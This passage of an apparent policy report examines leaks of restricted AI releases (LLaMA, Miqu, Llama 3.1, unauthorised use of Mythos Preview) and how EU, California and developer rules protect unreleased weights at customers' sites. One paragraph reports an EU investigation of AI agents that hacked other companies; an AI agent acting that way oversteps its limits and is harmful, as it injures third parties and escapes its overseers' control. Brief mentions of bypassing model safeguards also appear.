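No later account from Anthropic appears to be public. Anthropic continued to add partners after the leak. The programme began with about 50 organisations and expanded by roughly 150 in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Opens Claude Mythos To 150 Companies Just A Day After IPO*. Anthropic may have tightened those requirements because of the incident, or they may have been in place from the start.

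### Losing the weights and losing control of access

The table sets the four incidents side by side.

| Release | Who had permission | What got out | When | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers, number unknown | All the weights | About a week after applications opened | Defended sharing with researchers, then made Llama 2 open-weight |
| Miqu, 2024 | Staff at a few early-access customers | Three quantised versions of the weights | About four months after pretraining finished | Confirmed the leak and left the files up |
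| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Unknown, but probably Meta staff and launch partners | Apparently the full weights | About a day before release | Published the model as planned |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | 40 to 50 organisations, plus contractors | Use of the model | The day of the announcement | Investigated, then added partners |

Meta and Mistral could do nothing about the copies already on other people's computers. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic still had sole control of its model's weights, so it could end the group's access by cancelling a login. The group would then have kept only the answers it had saved.

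A developer can quickly withdraw a model it hosts, which was impossible with LLaMA once its weights had leaked. In a separate episode that June, the US government barred Anthropic from supplying two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said it had been given 90 minutes' notice.

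However, a developer can only shut out intruders it has noticed. Hart pointed out that Anthropic can log and track how people use its models, and so could have spotted the group. Yet Bloomberg reported that the group still had access after two weeks. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the problem from journalists, though it may have known earlier and kept quiet. A few people asking ordinary questions through a contractor's login are hard to tell apart from the contractor.

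Some damage from stolen access is also permanent. If the group had used Mythos to find an unknown flaw in widely used software, its members would still know about the flaw after Anthropic cut them off. Bloomberg's source said the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity, but the source was probably a member and had an obvious reason to say so. Only Anthropic's logs could confirm the claim.

The June shutdown also hurt customers. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, and several European politicians called for AI that foreign governments can't switch off. A customer worried about losing access will ask for a copy of the weights or choose an open model.

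### How many people, and why they did it

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the Mythos leak was "bound to happen". Anthropic had given about 40 companies access, but he thought that thousands of people at those companies could probably use the model.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If each of *N* people has the same small chance *p* of letting the model out, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is

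1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is about 2% with 20 people, 18% with 200, and 86% with 2,000. These numbers are only illustrative because people differ in their motives and opportunities, but they show why a developer gains more from giving fewer people access than from choosing slightly more trustworthy ones.

The count also has to include people outside the list of partners. The person whose login the group reportedly used worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, not for one of the companies in the announcement. The same may be true of Llama 3.1, which could have leaked from any company preparing to host it.

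None of the four incidents looks like theft for profit. Mistral's chief executive called the Miqu leaker over-enthusiastic. Someone posted LLaMA as a free torrent, and the request that Meta link to it was presumably a joke. The Llama 3.1 leak may have begun as an accident. The group that accessed Mythos reportedly used it for two weeks without attacking anything.

Each incident cost the developer little money. Meta wasn't selling LLaMA and was about to give Llama 3.1 away. Mistral had better models than Miqu on the way. Anthropic lost little revenue because only a handful of users gained access, but it had restricted Mythos for safety reasons, so any breach undercut the purpose of the restriction. The Verge called the breach embarrassingly unsophisticated. If the Mythos weights had leaked instead, the damage would probably have been much greater than in the other three cases, because attackers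 could have used the model indefinitely without being monitored.

### What is missing from the record

These four cases are well known because a restricted release leaked and the public found out. They show that one person can be enough to cause a leak, and that it can happen within a week or even a day. They can't be used to estimate how often restricted releases leak.

The leak rate is hard to estimate, partly because nobody has counted the releases that did not leak. Mistral has let customers host closed models since the Miqu leak, Google has given robotics testers a model to run on their own machines, and OpenAI shared the weights of its unreleased models with Microsoft. There is no public sign that any of these partners leaked weights, but there are surely many more arrangements that outsiders have never heard of. If three partner programmes have leaked weights, the rate is 10% if there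 have been 30 programmes and 0.1% if there have been 3,000, and the available evidence fits either total.

Known leaks can make restricted releases look riskier than they are. Miqu leaked even though Mistral had only a few early-access customers, but that doesn't by itself show that small programmes are very risky. If 50 developers each ran a small programme with a 2% chance of a leak, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them leaked, and people would then study that one closely and ignore the others.

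Not every leak becomes public. An enthusiast who wants others to use a model will post it, but a competitor or an intelligence service would rather keep it secret, and the developer may not know about the leak or may prefer not to disclose it. The Mythos group kept to a private forum, and its access might never have become known if somebody hadn't talked to Bloomberg. Even a public leak can go almost unnoticed, as the supposed Gemini Nano files on Hugging Face did.

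The known cases therefore mostly involve careless people and enthusiasts, and they aren't reliable evidence about skilled thieves. Lindner argued that if a random Discord group could get into Mythos, China already had. His worry is reasonable, since a state has more money and patience than a few hobbyists. But the hobbyists got in with a contractor's login and a lucky guess, and there is no public evidence that a Chinese group obtained the preview. In June, Semafor reported that US officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of bypassing the safeguards of the later Fable 5, but couldn't establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations.

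## What safety rules say about unreleased weights

The European Union and California now require some developers to protect weights they haven't published. The rules mostly concern the developer's own staff and data centres, so applying them to a copy on a customer's machine takes some interpretation. On the most natural reading, the copy still counts as unreleased and the developer has to protect it. Neither set of rules requires the customer to protect it.

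### Which models the EU's Code covers

The EU's AI Act sets extra obligations for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The site artificialintelligenceact.eu, which covers the law, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) puts the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these obligations into specific measures. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

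Miqu would have been far below the threshold of 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach it. That is about four times as many as Google used to train the larger of the first Gemma models.

Mistral Large 4 is probably above the threshold of 10^25 operations. Mistral trained it for two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, which would reach that total if each averaged about 480 trillion operations a second. That is roughly half the rated speed of an H100, and newer chips are faster.

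### A customer's copy under the Code

The Code's security duties for a model last until its weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". A private copy on a customer's server meets neither condition, so the duties continue. Companies that sign the Code also promise accountability for every stored copy "across all devices and locations", with no obvious exception for copies held by customers.

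The table compares the Code's main measures for unreleased weights with two ways of putting a model on a customer's premises.

| Measure in the Code | Readable files at a customer | Sealed machine at a customer |
|---|---|---|
| A register of every device that stores the weights | Possible, if the customer reports every copy | Possible, since the developer sets up each machine |
| Alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device | Only if the customer installs them | Less important, since the copied file is encrypted |
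| Encrypted storage, with the keys in a security chip | The customer can encrypt its disks, but its administrators can still open the files | Yes |
| Decryption only into memory that empties when the power goes off | No | Yes |
| Confidential computing "as appropriate" | No, on ordinary hardware | Yes, although physical attacks can defeat it |
| Physical access for necessary staff only, with regular inspections | Up to the customer | Up to the customer |

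Google's sealed servers fit most of these measures. Mistral gives customers readable files, which fits few of them, and a contract can't provide the missing protections unless it requires the customer to install them.

Under the Code, a signatory may replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Mistral could offer its contracts and watermarks as substitutes, but this would be hard to defend because the objective is to prevent unauthorised copying, and a watermark only helps to trace a copy afterwards.

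Sealed hardware may fall short too. Signatories have to plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The TEE.fail attack on server processors needed only a tiny fraction of that budget. Under the Code, these attackers start without access to the organisation, so they would first have to get into the customer's server room, but the customer's own engineers already have access to it.

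### Insiders who work for somebody else

The Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who could obtain unreleased weights. The measure applies to people who seek "work-related access with the Signatory", meaning the developer. A bank's system administrator doesn't work for Mistral, so this wording probably excludes the kind of person who leaked Miqu.

The Code's definition of insider threats covers accidental leaks and "hostile operations" by people with access to sensitive resources. It doesn't clearly cover someone who publishes a model on purpose out of enthusiasm, as the Miqu leaker seems to have done. A regulator would probably still treat that as an insider threat, because the drafters wanted the Code to be interpreted in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk.

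Samwald and colleagues require outside experts who test a model for a signatory to have appropriate information security of their own. This is relevant to the Mythos incident, in which outsiders reportedly used the login of someone who worked for such an evaluator. They set no equivalent condition for customers. The introduction to the Code says it is important to cooperate with licensees on risk, but the security measures don't explain what that involves.

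### When the duty ends

A model is exempt from the security duties if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one can be downloaded. But a closed model can become exempt without any decision by its developer, as soon as somebody else publishes a stronger one.

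The Code doesn't explain how to decide whether one model is inferior to another. Large 4 scored below two Chinese open-weight models in one set of security tests, but it may have been better than either at something else. Exempting a closed model whenever an open one beats it on a single test would exempt almost all closed models, while requiring it to be worse at everything would exempt almost none. The reading closest to the Code's purpose is to compare only dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks.

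A leak could also trigger the exemption, because the Code doesn't require the developer to be the one who publishes the weights. If a thief posts a strong model as a torrent, it is publicly available for download, and a rival could argue that its own weaker model no longer needs protecting. The AI Office might reject that argument, but it would have some merit, since attackers could use the leaked model anyway.

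An exempt model may still be subject to the separate rules on reporting incidents. A signatory must report a theft of weights to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. If the Code had applied to Miqu, and Mistral first knew that the model was its own on 31 January 2024, the first report would have been due by 5 February. Mistral's contracts require customers to report incidents to it immediately, which helps it meet the deadline. Signatories' reports go to regulators and not to the public, so the AI Office may eventually know how often partners leak models even if the public doesn't.

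### Who has signed, and what the EU has enforced

In August 2026 the signatories of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included Google and Mistral AI but not Alibaba. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the AI Act if it offers a covered model in the EU, but it has to prove its compliance another way.

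The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate AI models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the Commission didn't name the companies. Google and Mistral may therefore have had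 to answer questions about how they protect weights.

The Commission's best-known cases concern a different issue, AI agents that hacked other companies. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on an investigation of the agents' developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) noted in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

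There is no public sign so far of a fine or of any case about leaked weights. The procedure for fines was still a draft in October. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the AI Office would normally have five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A developer could therefore face a penalty long after a leak.

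### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* works mainly through disclosure. It requires a "large frontier developer" to write, implement and publish a framework for managing the risks of its most advanced models. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the revenue threshold for these companies is $500 million a year.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists one required subject as how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That wording describes the Miqu leak well, because a customer's employee is an external party and posting the weights online is an unauthorised transfer.

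The clause doesn't define "unreleased". A developer could argue that it released a model when it delivered the files to its first customer. That would be strange, because the law would then stop protecting the weights just as they became easier to steal. The more natural meaning is that the public can't download the weights.

The law leaves the level of protection largely to the developer. According to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the framework has to describe how the company implements its cybersecurity practices. The clause doesn't require encryption or sealed hardware, so a developer could write that it relies on contracts and yearly audits to protect customers' copies. That would look weak to readers, and the developer would have to follow what it wrote.

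This duty does not apply to smaller developers. The California Legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous in the future and might then require further legislation.

### What the developers promise

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the only detailed document of this kind from the three mixed developers. Google sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, called Critical Capability Levels, and recommends a security level for the weights of models that reach them. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

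Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+ for a model that is dangerous only because of its hacking skills. The measures may include a dedicated team for insider risks, background checks for people with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response. Controls to prevent "unilateral access", so that nobody can reach the weights alone, appear only at level 3, which Google recommends for models that substantially speed up AI research. These controls are the most likely to stop a single employee from copying a model.

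The framework's sections on risk and security don't mention Gemma, partners that hold weights, or servers on customers' premises. They allow Google to accept less security if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks, which could apply to a future Gemma. Since the recommendations apply to a model's weights wherever they are, the obvious reading is that a Gemini model above the cyber threshold needs the same protection on a bank's own servers as in Google's data centre. Google hasn't confirmed this.

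Its one allowance for partners is that Google may skip its full test of dangerous abilities before giving a model to a small number of "trusted testers", if its internal reviewers consider the remaining risk acceptable. It also treats small private deployments as less risky than public ones. This makes sense for hosted access, where fewer users means fewer chances for misuse, but less sense if the testers hold readable weights, because one employee can make them public within an hour.

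The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new security level but criticises the framework for relying on Google's own judgment, with little outside accountability. That matters for customers' copies because Google can decide that security below the recommended level is adequate.

Mistral doesn't appear to have published a comparable framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve published policies, including those of Google, Meta and Cohere. Mistral may still have an unpublished framework. Signatories of the EU's Code with covered models have to write one and show it to the AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

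Alibaba doesn't appear to have published a framework either, though the evidence is a year old. In a comparison of eight companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risks, named frameworks for five and apparently none for Alibaba Cloud. Without a framework or a signature on the Code, Alibaba has made no public commitment on how it would protect a closed Qwen model installed at a customer's site.

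### A weak model, like Miqu

If a customer's employee leaked a model like Miqu today, the EU's security duties wouldn't apply, because the model would be below the training threshold and weaker than many open ones. SB 53 wouldn't apply to a start-up as small as Mistral was in 2024. Under Google's framework, a model below all the danger thresholds needs no special security.

A developer's protection would then depend on its contract. Mistral's current terms would give it some protection, which a developer with a careless contract would lack. This gap seems acceptable, since the developer bears most of the loss and can decide for itself how much risk to take.

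### A strong cyber model at a customer

The rules matter much more if a developer gives a bank the readable weights of a closed model that is better at attacking computer systems than any open one. If the developer has signed the Code and the model is above the threshold, the security duties apply in full. The developer would struggle to justify leaving the weights readable on an ordinary server, and would probably have to use sealed hardware or host the model itself.

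The early-access version of Large 4 for Orange Cyberdefense may come close to this case. Mistral has published the base model, so it no longer has to protect those weights. But the Code treats versions tuned for different purposes as separate where the context requires it, and applies the exemption by comparing individual versions. If the specialised version is better at cyberattacks than every downloadable model, Mistral probably still has to protect it, including any copy that Orange hosts itself.

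Contracts could cover some of what the rules miss. Neither the Code nor SB 53 lets a regulator hold the bank responsible for the weights, but the developer can make the bank liable and require it to limit access, as Mistral's published terms do. Those terms don't require the bank to check the backgrounds of its administrators, who are best placed to copy the model, and the Code's background checks probably don't cover them either. The administrators may go unvetted unless the developer negotiates checks or the bank chooses to do them.

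The gap is wider outside Europe and California. If a developer that hasn't signed the Code installed a strong model for a government in Asia, it's possible that neither law would apply. Chinese developers may need an export licence under the draft list, but the licence wouldn't necessarily protect the model after delivery.

### Whether strict duties would end customer-held weights

Strict duties could push developers to stop giving customers weights at all. A small developer can't easily manage encryption, registers and inspections at dozens of sites, while Google already has sealed machines to sell. Customers who want to be independent of their supplier might then have to choose between a large cloud company and an open model with no special protection. Google argues that for cyber risks, defenders could adapt after a theft, so the innovation lost to security above level 2+ would probably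 outweigh the benefit. It adds that strict security does little good unless the whole industry adopts it.

The EU's duties apply only to models that are above a high threshold and more capable than any model available for download. Few customers need to hold readable copies of those. Most of Mistral's closed models are specialised tools that are unlikely to qualify. For the few models that do, the rules are meant to reduce the number of readable copies. The Code also lets developers introduce protections in stages as models become more capable, so a small company doesn't need all of them at once.

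The reply is convincing as long as strong open models keep appearing, because each one exempts some of the less capable closed models. If more developers stop publishing their best models, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, closed models will overtake open ones and the duties will apply to more of the copies that customers hold. That would raise costs for small developers that sell customer-held weights, and for their customers.
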